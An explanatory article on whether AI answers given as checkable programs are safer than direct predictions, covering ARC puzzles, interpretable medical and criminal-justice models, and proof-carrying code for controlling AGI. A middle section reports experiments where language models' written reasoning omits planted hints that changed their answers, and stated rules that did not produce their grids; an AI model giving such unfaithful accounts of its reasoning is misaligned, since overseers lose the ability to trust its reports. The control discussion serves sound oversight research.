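# Readable rules or direct predictions: whether AI systems are safer when their answers come as programs people can check

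## Two ways to answer from a few examples, and what can be checked in each

Machine-learning systems often have to work out what to do from a few examples. Someone gives the system several inputs with the right output for each, then asks for the output for a new input. The system can look for a rule that explains the examples, usually a short computer program, and run it on the new input, which researchers call induction. Or it can go from the examples to the new output without first finding a rule. This is direct prediction, which researchers also call transduction.

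The choice matters for safety because people can read, run and test a program, and sometimes prove things about it, before they rely on it. They have much less to examine when they get only an output. Many researchers therefore prefer AI systems that give their answers as programs, while others think the benefit is smaller than it looks or that the drawbacks outweigh it.

### One puzzle, two kinds of answer

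Much of the research that compares the two methods uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Each puzzle, or task, has two or more pairs of grids (typically three) that show a transformation, and at least one further grid for the solver to transform. Grids are at most 30 by 30, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. The solver gets two attempts at each new grid.

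ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*, a manual for people entering a competition on these puzzles, includes a small sample task. A two-by-two grid with a single 1 becomes four 1s, one with a single 4 becomes four 4s, and one with a single 6 becomes four 6s. The solver has to work out what a grid with a single 8 becomes, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, and ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each of its tasks within two attempts.

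In one ARC-AGI-2 task, every plus-shaped cluster of yellow cells turns light blue. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) prints this task next to a program that solves it. The solver sees three worked pairs and a new grid, but never the rule in words. The example below is a smaller illustration with one worked pair, and its grids and code are not from the paper. As in ARC's coding, 4 stands for yellow and 8 for light blue, and 0 is the background.

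```
Worked input     Worked output     New input
0 4 0 0 0 0      0 8 0 0 0 0       0 0 0 0 4 0
4 4 4 0 4 0      8 8 8 0 4 0       4 4 0 4 4 4
0 4 0 0 4 0      0 8 0 0 4 0       4 4 0 0 4 0
0 0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0 0       4 4 0 0 0 0
```

A system that works by induction might return this function in the programming language Python:

```python
def solve(grid):
    out = [row[:] for row in grid]
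    for r in range(1, len(grid) - 1):
        for c in range(1, len(grid[0]) - 1):
            plus = [(r, c), (r-1, c), (r+1, c), (r, c-1), (r, c+1)]
            if all(grid[i][j] == 4 for i, j in plus):
                for i, j in plus:
                    out[i][j] = 8
    return out
```

The function copies the grid and then visits every cell that is not on the edge. It looks at that cell and its four neighbours, and if all five are yellow it turns them light blue in the copy. On the new input it gives:

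```
0 0 0 0 8 0
4 4 0 8 8 8
4 4 0 0 8 0
4 4 0 0 0 0
```

A direct-prediction system returns only this last grid. ARC scores both kinds of answer the same way, but with direct prediction the person who asked gets 24 numbers instead of a function they can reuse.

### How each method arrives at its answer

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, set out both methods in the same notation. Write x_train and y_train for the worked inputs and outputs, x_test for the new input and y_test for the output that the solver has to find. Induction means finding a function f such that

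f(x_train) = y_train

and then answering y_test = f(x_test). Direct prediction has no f. A neural network t takes in the worked pairs and the new input together and assigns a probability to every possible output, and the answer is the most probable one:

y_test = the y that maximises t(y | x_train, y_train, x_test).

To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same artificial puzzles, one to output Python code and the other to output grids. Each solved many tasks that the other missed. Python programs generated the puzzles, so even the network that predicted grids directly had learned from the output of code.

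Nobody has a formula that yields f, so induction relies on program search. The network writes B candidate programs, and a computer runs each one on the worked inputs and discards any that gets a worked output wrong. The system then runs the remaining programs, called fitting programs, on x_test and either picks one of their outputs at random or takes the output that most of them produce. Li and colleagues used values of B up to 20,000. Chollet and colleagues recount early results on ARC by Ryan Greenblatt, who had the language model GPT-4o write thousands of programs per task. If no candidate fits, the search produces no answer, whereas a direct predictor always produces one.

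A program that fits the worked pairs but gives the wrong answer on the new input is called a false positive. For example, the rule "turn the largest yellow cluster light blue" reproduces the worked pair above, because the plus has five cells and the bar beside it has only two. But in the new input the largest cluster is the block of six at the left, so the rule recolours the block and leaves the plus yellow. A second worked pair with two pluses in it would have ruled out this program, but ARC supplies only a few pairs, and other wrong rules can fit all of them.

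Researchers must also choose a language for the programs. Many have used a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming vocabulary made for one kind of task. A DSL for ARC has ready-made operations such as rotating or mirroring a grid. A computer can search through combinations of these operations, but the number of combinations grows rapidly as programs get longer. The DSL that Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built has 91 functions. Li and colleagues argue that any restriction on the language shuts out some programs that a task might need, so they kept full Python and added a library of helper functions. A computer can check programs in either kind of language by running them against the examples, but a DSL also gives readers a limited list of operations to audit, as Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out.

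### Four kinds of check

*Reading* a rule means going through it and comparing it with what one wants. Someone who reads the function above may notice that it does not require a plus to stand alone. Given a solid three-by-three yellow square, it would turn the plus in the middle light blue and leave the corners yellow. The worked pair does not show whether that is right, because no grid in the example contains such a case.

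*Running the rule on new inputs* doesn't require understanding the code. A person can draw the yellow square, run the function and look at the result. But they need some idea of what the right result would be, and they learn only how the rule handles the inputs they try.

*Testing against the examples* doesn't require a person, because the examples already include the right outputs. Program search runs this check thousands of times. It rules out bad programs much more reliably than it confirms good ones. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found that programs that failed the examples almost never got the new input right, but many that passed also got it wrong.

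*Proving a property* covers every possible input. Testing cannot, because there are 10^900 different grids of the largest size alone. For example, one can prove that the function above never changes a cell that is not yellow. Only the line that sets a cell to 8 changes any colour, and it runs only if the test above it has found that all five cells of the plus are yellow. In formal verification, a computer checks this kind of argument step by step against a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. The proof is only as useful as the specification. The "largest yellow cluster" rule never changes a non-yellow cell either, so it would also pass. A specification strong enough to exclude it would have to mention plus shapes, but on an ARC task the solver is still trying to find out that the rule involves them.

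These checks carry over only partly to an answer that comes without a program.

| Check | Program | Bare prediction | Prediction with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Yes; the text is what runs | There is no rule to read | Yes, but the text may not be what produced the answer |
| Running on new inputs | Yes, with the same code each time | Only by asking the network for a fresh prediction | The same, or a person applies the stated rule by hand |
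| Testing against the examples | Automatic | No | By hand, if the text states a rule |
| Proving a property | Yes, given a specification | Not of the rule; only of the network, a far larger object | Only after someone turns the text into code |

The two methods differ most in the third row. A direct prediction gives a grid only for the new input, so nobody can check it against the worked pairs. Running the network several times shows whether its answers agree, but it can make the same mistake each time. If the network correctly predicts the output of a worked pair that was hidden from it, that is some evidence of its general reliability on the task, but it doesn't check the grid for the new input.

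People can test a direct predictor on new inputs, but this tells them less than running a program, which applies the same rule to every input. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave openly available reasoning models 1,600 new ARC-style tasks with ten test inputs each. The most accurate model got about 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the tasks. If errors at a 63% success rate were random, only about 1% of tasks would have all ten grids right, so success does cluster by task. Still, getting one grid right was a poor guarantee of getting the next one right.

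### When the prediction comes with reasons

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and users can also ask them to state the rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models for an output grid and the rule in plain English. In one task the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead gave a rule that sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the number that encodes each colour, and deleted the first two. Those numbers are arbitrary labels, so the rule fit the examples only by coincidence, and the resulting grid was wrong. The researchers could identify the mistake because the model had stated its rule.

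The researchers also found flawed rules behind correct answers. About 27% of the correct grids from Gemini and OpenAI's o3 came with a rule that missed the intended idea or did not fit the examples, compared with about 7% for people, although the researchers could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules. One team member had to classify each rule by hand and another had to review it, whereas a computer could have run a program instantly.

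A deeper problem is that the stated rule may not be what produced the grid. Beger and colleagues found that grid and rule matched in over 90% of the cases they examined, which is somewhat reassuring, but they note that it is no guarantee. Experiments that plant a cause give more direct evidence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 openly available models and measured how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These figures are uncertain because they depend on how responses are classified. Young had earlier found that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a review of the field, cites work suggesting that reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete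 rather than misleading, because the model had a limited budget for computation. Either way, a reader who relies on the reasoning can miss what drove the answer.

A program avoids this particular gap because the computer gets the answer by running the same text that people read. Some systems take advantage of this by turning a question into code and running it, but Young observes that this works only when the question can feasibly be translated.

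### The program and its author

People can inspect the program here, which is different from inspecting the system that wrote it. In the early years of ARC, the difference hardly mattered. The entry that won the 2020 competition found its programs by brute-force search, so people could read the search code as well as its results. Today a neural network usually writes the programs. Li and colleagues used a version of Llama, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the latter group ran their evolutionary search (which repeatedly alters and recombines programs) without a language model, it found no fitting program for any of 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

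Such a network is opaque, because even a reader with access to its billions of stored numbers cannot see from them why it gave an answer. Anthropic, an AI company that studies the inner workings of its own models, calls making them transparent "a significant scientific challenge".

Checking the program partly avoids this problem. Once a program has passed, people can store it and run it without the network, so nothing inside the network can affect the result any more. But they have learned little about why the network proposed this program over another that fits equally well, or what it will propose for the next task, and the next program will need its own checks. Networks also tend to add comments explaining what each part of the code is for. The computer skips these comments when it runs the program, so they deserve no more trust than any other written reasoning.

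A mistake in a coloured grid harms nobody, but the choice between programs and direct predictions also comes up in more serious work. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also used their method to write programs that correct errors in quantum computers, and Li and colleagues mention robot control as another use for explicit code. The safety question is whether people are better off with a system that has to answer in programs, given that it may then fail some tasks and that checks may miss some faults.

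Researchers take four broad positions on whether AI systems are safer when their answers come as programs people can check. Some argue that people should use readable rules where a mistake could do serious harm, because they can then find and correct faults before anyone gets hurt. Others would train a neural network, extract what it has learned as code, and prove that the code meets a specification. A third, more sceptical group replies that a program or rule list can be too large or tangled for anyone to understand, even if every line is explicit. A fourth group prefers the most accurate system, with careful testing of its answers, to a less accurate one with readable rules.

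## The case for rules that people can read

People who want readable rules wherever a mistake could do serious harm worry about control. If nobody can follow how a system gets its answers, nobody can tell when it has gone wrong or how to fix it. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, made this argument in the 1980s, using chess programs and control rooms as examples.

### The human window

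Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, warned that computers outside the "human window" would become "so complex and opaque that they will be impossible to control". The window contains the systems people can follow, which must have both memory and reasoning on a human scale. People can't follow a system that stores an enormous number of answers and does almost no reasoning, or one that stores little and works through millions of steps to reach each answer.

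One example is a chess program by Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories. It played the ending of king and queen against king and rook from a table that gave a move for each of about four million positions. In 1977 Thompson invited two International Masters to play the queen's side against it. Every position they faced was winning for them, but after many attempts they still had not won. The program kept moving its king and rook apart, which players learn never to do. It gave no reasons for its moves, and nobody, including Thompson, could explain them except by saying that they were in the table.

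Michie and Johnston wanted machines to store their knowledge in concepts that people already use, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Openness alone was not enough, since anyone could have looked up any entry in that table. They thought expert systems, programs built from if-then rules, were a start. Mycin, a medical expert system, could show a doctor how it had reached a conclusion. Another program, for diagnosing acute abdominal pain, could not do this, and doctors used it only under pressure from their superiors even though it could have saved lives.

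Readable rules matter most when a system's decision looks wrong. Suppose an automatic air traffic control system grounds flights for no visible reason. Its supervisors have to decide whether it has broken down or has picked up something they missed. The instruction alone doesn't help them, and a complete record of the calculation is too long to read. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators made more mistakes because they were flooded with alarms, meter readings and print-outs, according to Michie and Johnston. They wanted decisions to be "scrutable but refutable", so that a person could examine the grounds for a decision and overrule it.

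They accepted that this would reduce performance, but thought it worthwhile because machines, unlike people, were getting cheaper. They also limited the demand to complex or high-stakes work, and saw no harm in an opaque program that scheduled jobs well. They had "little doubt" that the machines of the 1990s would be unusable if designers carried on as before, a forecast that was too gloomy, at least about the date. Their stories of baffled operators show that confusion is dangerous, but none of them compares a readable system with an unreadable one on the same job.

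By 1996 Michie had a more specific remedy. In *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle*, he and Muggleton proposed that software that interacts with people should have two layers. One would be ordinary code that runs fast. The other would state the software's knowledge and goals in logic, and users could question it while the program runs. They called an interaction intelligible if the concepts the machine uses in it are logically equivalent to concepts the person has.

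One example was an electronic diary. A user has a meeting every Thursday, except on public holidays and their children's birthdays. They click on a handful of correct dates and a few incorrect ones. The program induces a general rule from these examples, puts it into plain language and asks the user to confirm it. This was only a design proposal, and researchers did not test until later whether people understand rules that machines have learned.

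### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, researchers mostly based in Pittsburgh were trying to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Doctors could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is much cheaper and usually more comfortable. The models learned from thousands of cases instead of a few, but the researchers faced the same choice between an explicit rule and an opaque predictor.

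Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. The records came from 78 American hospitals and held 46 facts about each patient, such as age, temperature and whether they had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The models included a neural network with roughly 600 weights and logistic regression, which multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

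A third method learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two examples. A patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5 is at low risk, and a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 60 is at high risk. When rules conflicted about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the higher total. Each rule was easy to read, but the rule sets that Cooper and colleagues tested had between 90 and 427 rules.

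To compare the models, the researchers took the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients this way, fewer than 1.5% of them had died, whichever model was used. For any share between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues estimated that showing a statistically significant difference between logistic regression and any other model would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients.

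The rule learner then produced an odd rule, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team took this to the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals tended to admit them at once, often straight to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that a smaller share of them died.

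The rule was true of the records, but it would have been dangerous to use. The model was meant to decide who needed hospital treatment, and a doctor who followed the rule might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had made them low-risk.

The researchers already knew in general that their data could mislead them. All the patients in the database had been in hospital, so Cooper and colleagues had to assume, as they acknowledged, that a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They could not get ideal data, because doctors would have had to send patients home at random, including some who were severely ill. The team learned from the asthma rule that the assumption failed for patients with asthma.

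*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team concluded the neural network must have learned the same pattern, since it had the same data. They could have fixed that fault, for example by removing asthmatics from the data and retraining the network, but they had no way of knowing what else needed fixing. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get prompt and aggressive care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team therefore dropped the network and used readable models such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

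This account dates from about twenty years after the events, and the 1995 and 1997 papers do not mention the asthma rule. It also relies on an inference that the network treated asthma as lowering risk. The team could have tested this by changing the asthma entry in patients' records from "no" to "yes" and seeing whether the predicted risk fell, but they had not thought to ask about asthma until they read the rules. They could still have tested all 46 facts this way, although a network's response to one fact may depend on the others, and the number of combinations is enormous.

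### What the team gave up

The accuracy lost through the decision is hard to estimate. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They report that the network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the data described above. On a second set of patients, they report a wide gap, 0.86 against 0.77.

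The second comparison comes from *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The researchers trained models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686, some of whom had been treated at home. The models predicted severe complications and intensive care as well as deaths. The network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on only 1,200 of the same patients, and the researchers suspected that their way of choosing variables had hurt the final version. A set of 35 learned rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly different from the network, so in this study the team could have used readable rules with little or no loss of accuracy.

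They also estimated how much money the network might save. It would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, and five of those 394 had a severe outcome. Doctors had actually sent 280 home, also with five severe outcomes. Across American emergency departments, a proportional drop in admissions would save about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars. This is a serious argument for using the best predictor available, since withholding a good model can also harm patients and hospitals. However, 132 of the 394 patients had received hospital treatment. The estimate assumes that they would have done equally well at home, and a similar assumption had failed for asthmatics.

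### A readable model that matched the network

Two decades after the original study, Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM gives every fact about the patient its own curve, reads a score off each curve and adds up the scores. If p is the probability of death and x₁ to xₙ are the facts, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

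where b sets the average risk and each f is a curve that the computer learns from the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A GAM's curves can bend, so the risk from age can stay flat until 50, rise slowly until about 66 and then climb steeply.

A reader can work out a prediction by hand. The average risk of about 10% corresponds to b = −2.2. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else about the patient contributes zero, the total is −0.85, or a 30% risk of death. The researchers also let the model include pairs of facts, such as age together with cancer, and displayed each pair as a coloured map. The finished pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs.

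They ran the same methods on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for both problems. Random forests and LogitBoost combine large numbers of decision trees and are hard to read.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
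| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

This comparison does not include the neural network of the 1990s, but Caruana writes that the new model was as accurate as the best networks the team had trained on the data.

The new model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, as its graph plainly showed. Other graphs showed the same pattern for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana later added heart disease to the list. The likely explanation is again that these patients get care sooner and get more of it. The rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those patterns in the 1990s. Caruana believes the old network had learned them too.

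Some graphs exposed faults in the data. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape, and it turned out that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The hospitals' database had entered a zero for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or missing.

The curves are easy to misread, though. Caruana and colleagues warn that they show correlations, not causes, and that a curve can change shape when someone adds or removes another fact and retrains the model. Size is also a problem. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers illustrated it with three patients, showing the six largest contributions to each one's risk.

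### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against relying on explanations of opaque models for decisions that can seriously affect people's lives. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses explanations that come from a second, simpler model built to imitate the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead of the original. Otherwise, it is sometimes wrong about what the original does. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and people can't tell which explanations are wrong.

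Even an imitation that gives the right outputs may compute them differently from the original. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a system that used only those could have produced the same result. COMPAS is a trade secret, so outsiders cannot inspect it to find out whether it depends on race.

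One objection is that an explanation may be useful without being complete, and Rudin partly concedes this. She describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which describes the equipment and not the patient's lungs. She thinks even an added explanation would have revealed this. Young's experiments with planted hints support her worry about faithfulness, although the language models in those experiments wrote their own explanations.

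For contrast with COMPAS, Rudin offers a complete model for predicting an arrest within two years:

```
If age is 18-20 and sex is male:            predict arrest
Else if age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences: predict arrest
Else if more than 3 prior offences:          predict arrest
Else:                                        predict no arrest
```

A computer found this list with an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the rule list that minimises

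(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The number λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to eliminate most of them, and it found the best list for this dataset in under a minute. On data from Broward County in Florida, the three rules had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information.

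The short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make typing errors. If they get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin notes that such mistakes have sometimes determined whether a person got bail.

According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and people could probably read it if the company published it. Matching COMPAS therefore doesn't show that three rules can match a strong neural network. But she also cites other studies in which readable and standard machine-learning methods predicted re-arrest about equally well.

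### Whether readable rules cost accuracy

Michie and Johnston thought that people would have to give up performance to get transparency, and the pneumonia team believed they were doing so. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. Her claim is about structured data, meaning tables in which each column already stands for something meaningful, such as age or number of arrests. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data once it is properly prepared. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did, because the team could use them to find and correct errors in the data.

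The pneumonia results mostly fit this. Thirty-five rules came close to the network in 2005, and the GAM matched it ten years later. The readmission results are more mixed, since logistic regression was 0.03 behind the best opaque model and only the newer readable methods closed the gap. Caruana and colleagues begin their paper by saying that people often do have to choose between accuracy and intelligibility. The two positions are closer than they sound, because "readable" covers everything from a three-rule list to a model with thousands of curves, and insisting on the short list sometimes means accepting lower accuracy.

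Rudin's claim also does not carry over easily to problems with raw input. In ARC puzzles, for example, the solver has to discover which cells belong together, and Li and colleagues' program-writing network failed on many puzzles that their direct predictor solved. Rudin believes that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image-recognition networks without losing accuracy, but she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. She also admits that readable models take more expert time and computation to build, but argues that this is a smaller burden than a flawed model in a court or a hospital.

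### What a readable rule buys

Supporters mainly hope to find faults before anyone gets hurt. In a talk in August 2017, Caruana imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95, and said it would still be unsafe to use until an expert could understand and edit it. The pneumonia study is good evidence that reading a model's rules can expose a fault that accuracy scores miss. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and had received the same kind of care, so a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk scored well. But the readers found only the fault that the rule learner happened to show them, and missed the ones about chest pain and heart disease for twenty years. They also needed to know what the model was for. An insurer forecasting how many patients will die would want to keep the asthma rule, because it makes the forecast more accurate.

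The second benefit is that people can edit a readable rule. In the GAM, a doctor can flatten the asthma curve to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other curves. Caruana advises against deleting asthma from the data, because related facts such as wheezing could then carry part of the same misleading pattern, and it would be harder to see. The doctor has to rely on medical judgement to decide how high the corrected curve should be, because the records don't show how many asthmatics would have died at home. The study shows that such a correction is easy to make, but neither of Caruana's accounts reports a trial of whether patients did better under the corrected model.

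Responsibility is the third benefit, and the argument for it comes mainly from Rudin. A company can profit from an opaque model without answering for individual predictions, while a prisoner may spend extra years in jail because of a typing error that nobody can trace. She suggests that governments could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The pneumonia study provides little evidence about responsibility, since the team dropped the network before it could harm a patient and nobody had to answer for it.

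## The case for turning what a network has learned into verified code

People can miss faults when they check a rule by reading it, as the pneumonia team missed some dangerous patterns for twenty years. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a check that doesn't require anyone to read the program. Neural networks would discover how to do a task, AI would rewrite that knowledge as ordinary code, and the code would run only if it came with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification.

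They are mainly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They argue that testing can't make such a system safe, because a hostile AGI could find weaknesses the testers missed. But no AGI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

### The proposal

People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help them make it complete. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks proofs. A worldwide industry standard would require powerful hardware to run only code that has an acceptable proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would apply the standard first to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then to the chips that run AGI and the factories that make them.

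The systems people finally used would generally be traditional software rather than neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro think networks are powerful because of how they learn. Small changes to a network's stored numbers change its answers gradually, so training can improve it step by step. A search through all possible Python programs can't rely on such gradual improvement. Once training is over, a network is one way of carrying out a calculation, and they expect traditional software to do it equally well. This assumes that someone can find the equivalent program.

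They also argue that only proof can guarantee control. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it. That is true, but a proof that exists may be far too long for anyone to find, so a system that nobody has managed to prove safe may still be safe.

### How proof-carrying code works

The computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in the late 1990s. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof about it, and whoever wants to run the program only has to check the proof. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, use the example of a program that finds the largest number in a list. The exchange would go like this:

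1. The user writes a specification. It has a precondition P, which describes the allowed inputs, and a postcondition Q, which describes a correct output. Here P requires that the list is not empty. Q requires that the output is in the list and is at least as large as every number in it.
2. The supplier writes a program π and a proof that, for every input x, if P(x) holds, then π(x) finishes and Q(x, π(x)) holds.
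3. A proof checker on the user's computer goes through the proof. Every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and the conclusion must be about this exact program and specification.
4. The computer runs the program if the proof passes and refuses it otherwise.

The proof can follow the structure of the program. If the list has one number, the program returns it, which is obviously right. If the list is longer, the program finds the largest of the remaining numbers and returns the larger of that and the first number. If the answer for the shorter list is right, so is the answer for the longer one. This argument covers lists of every length.

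The user doesn't need to know whether the supplier is competent or honest, and the supplier can even be an opaque neural network. A false step in the proof fails the check, and if someone alters the program afterwards, the proof no longer applies to it. Finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is quick. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a proof checker written in 300 lines of Python, short enough for people to examine closely. Users still have to trust the checker, the specification and the hardware.

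### Extracting a program from a network

A language model can write the code directly, or another AI can study a trained network and translate what it has learned into code. Translation depends on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that automatically translates what small networks have learned into code.

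The networks in this study read a list one item at a time and update stored numbers, called the hidden state, after each item. For binary addition, MIPS first looks for the smallest network that gets every test answer right. Many different settings of a network's numbers produce the same behaviour, so MIPS then simplifies the network by converting its numbers to a standard form and rounding those that are close to whole numbers.

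Next, MIPS examines the hidden states. In the addition network, 10,000 of them formed four tight clusters, the number of combinations that two binary digits can have. MIPS replaces each cluster with a pair of digits, so that a finite table can describe everything the network does. Finally, it searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop. This is the program it found for addition, slightly condensed and with clearer variable names:

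```python
def add(s, t):
    carry = 0
    answer = []
    for i in range(10):
        digit = carry ^ s[i] ^ t[i]
        carry = carry + s[i] + t[i] > 1
        answer.append(digit)
    return answer
```

The lists s and t hold the binary digits of two numbers, lowest digit first. The symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of the values it joins are 1. The program writes down a digit for each position, and carries a 1 whenever at least two of the three values are 1, much as children learn to add in columns. The network had learned to carry from examples alone. The researchers then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, including ones outside the test set, though they had to do this step by hand.

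MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13, including binary addition, and GPT-4 alone solved 11, including finding the smallest number so far in a list. Both solved another 19, and neither solved the last 19. Michaud and colleagues did not intend this as a contest, and it would not have been a fair one, because they had dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly. GPT-4 also saw only a ten-item input list and its output, with three attempts per task, while the networks trained on 4,096 examples at each of at least 10,000 steps. The results therefore don't show how to find a rule from a few examples.

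MIPS also fails when a network's states are not neatly separated. A few wrong entries in the table can prevent it from finding a formula. Some networks store information in continuous quantities, so no finite table describes them. Even a successfully extracted program can be hard to read. Without the simplifying step, a program for adding the last five numbers in a list was full of constants such as 483 and −187. With it, the program stored five numbers and added them up.

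In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark called the adder a toy example but also used it to support a proposal to outlaw AGI that lacks provable safety bounds. The adder is one case in which the whole process worked, on a network whose hidden state amounts to two binary digits. The largest hidden state in the study had only 81 numbers.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists priorities for AI safety research, following an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. One priority is verifiable program synthesis, which means turning part of what a network has learned into formally verified code. It notes that this also reduces capability, because a system may be able to write down only some of what it knows. A physicist could program a method they had discovered for steering rockets, but not the exact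 image processing they use to recognise their mother.

Tegmark helped coordinate the writing of this document, and the remark qualifies his earlier expectation that code would perform as well as the network. An equivalent program might run just as efficiently, but it is useful only if someone can find it. The loss sometimes improves safety, since a rocket controller that can only steer has fewer ways to cause harm, but it is a serious defect in a car that has to recognise pedestrians. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that explicit software won't beat machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. People will therefore keep using networks for those tasks and will need some other way to make them safe.

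Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) is more optimistic about how much can be written down. Ruthenis wants to produce a symbolic model of the world that people could learn to read, separate from any AI that acts on it. People could then use the model to solve problems such as AI safety. Reading it would be like understanding a vast codebase and learning new physics from a textbook at the same time.

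The method is to compress a large and varied body of data as far as possible. The shortest description would state each regularity only once, so it would have to be well organised. It might still be unreadable, so Ruthenis would measure its length in a language people already know, such as Python. A neural network would be a long description by this measure, because each of its stored numbers adds to the length. Earlier systems that learned by searching through symbolic structures mostly failed, but Ruthenis requires only the result to be symbolic, so the learning could happen in some other way.

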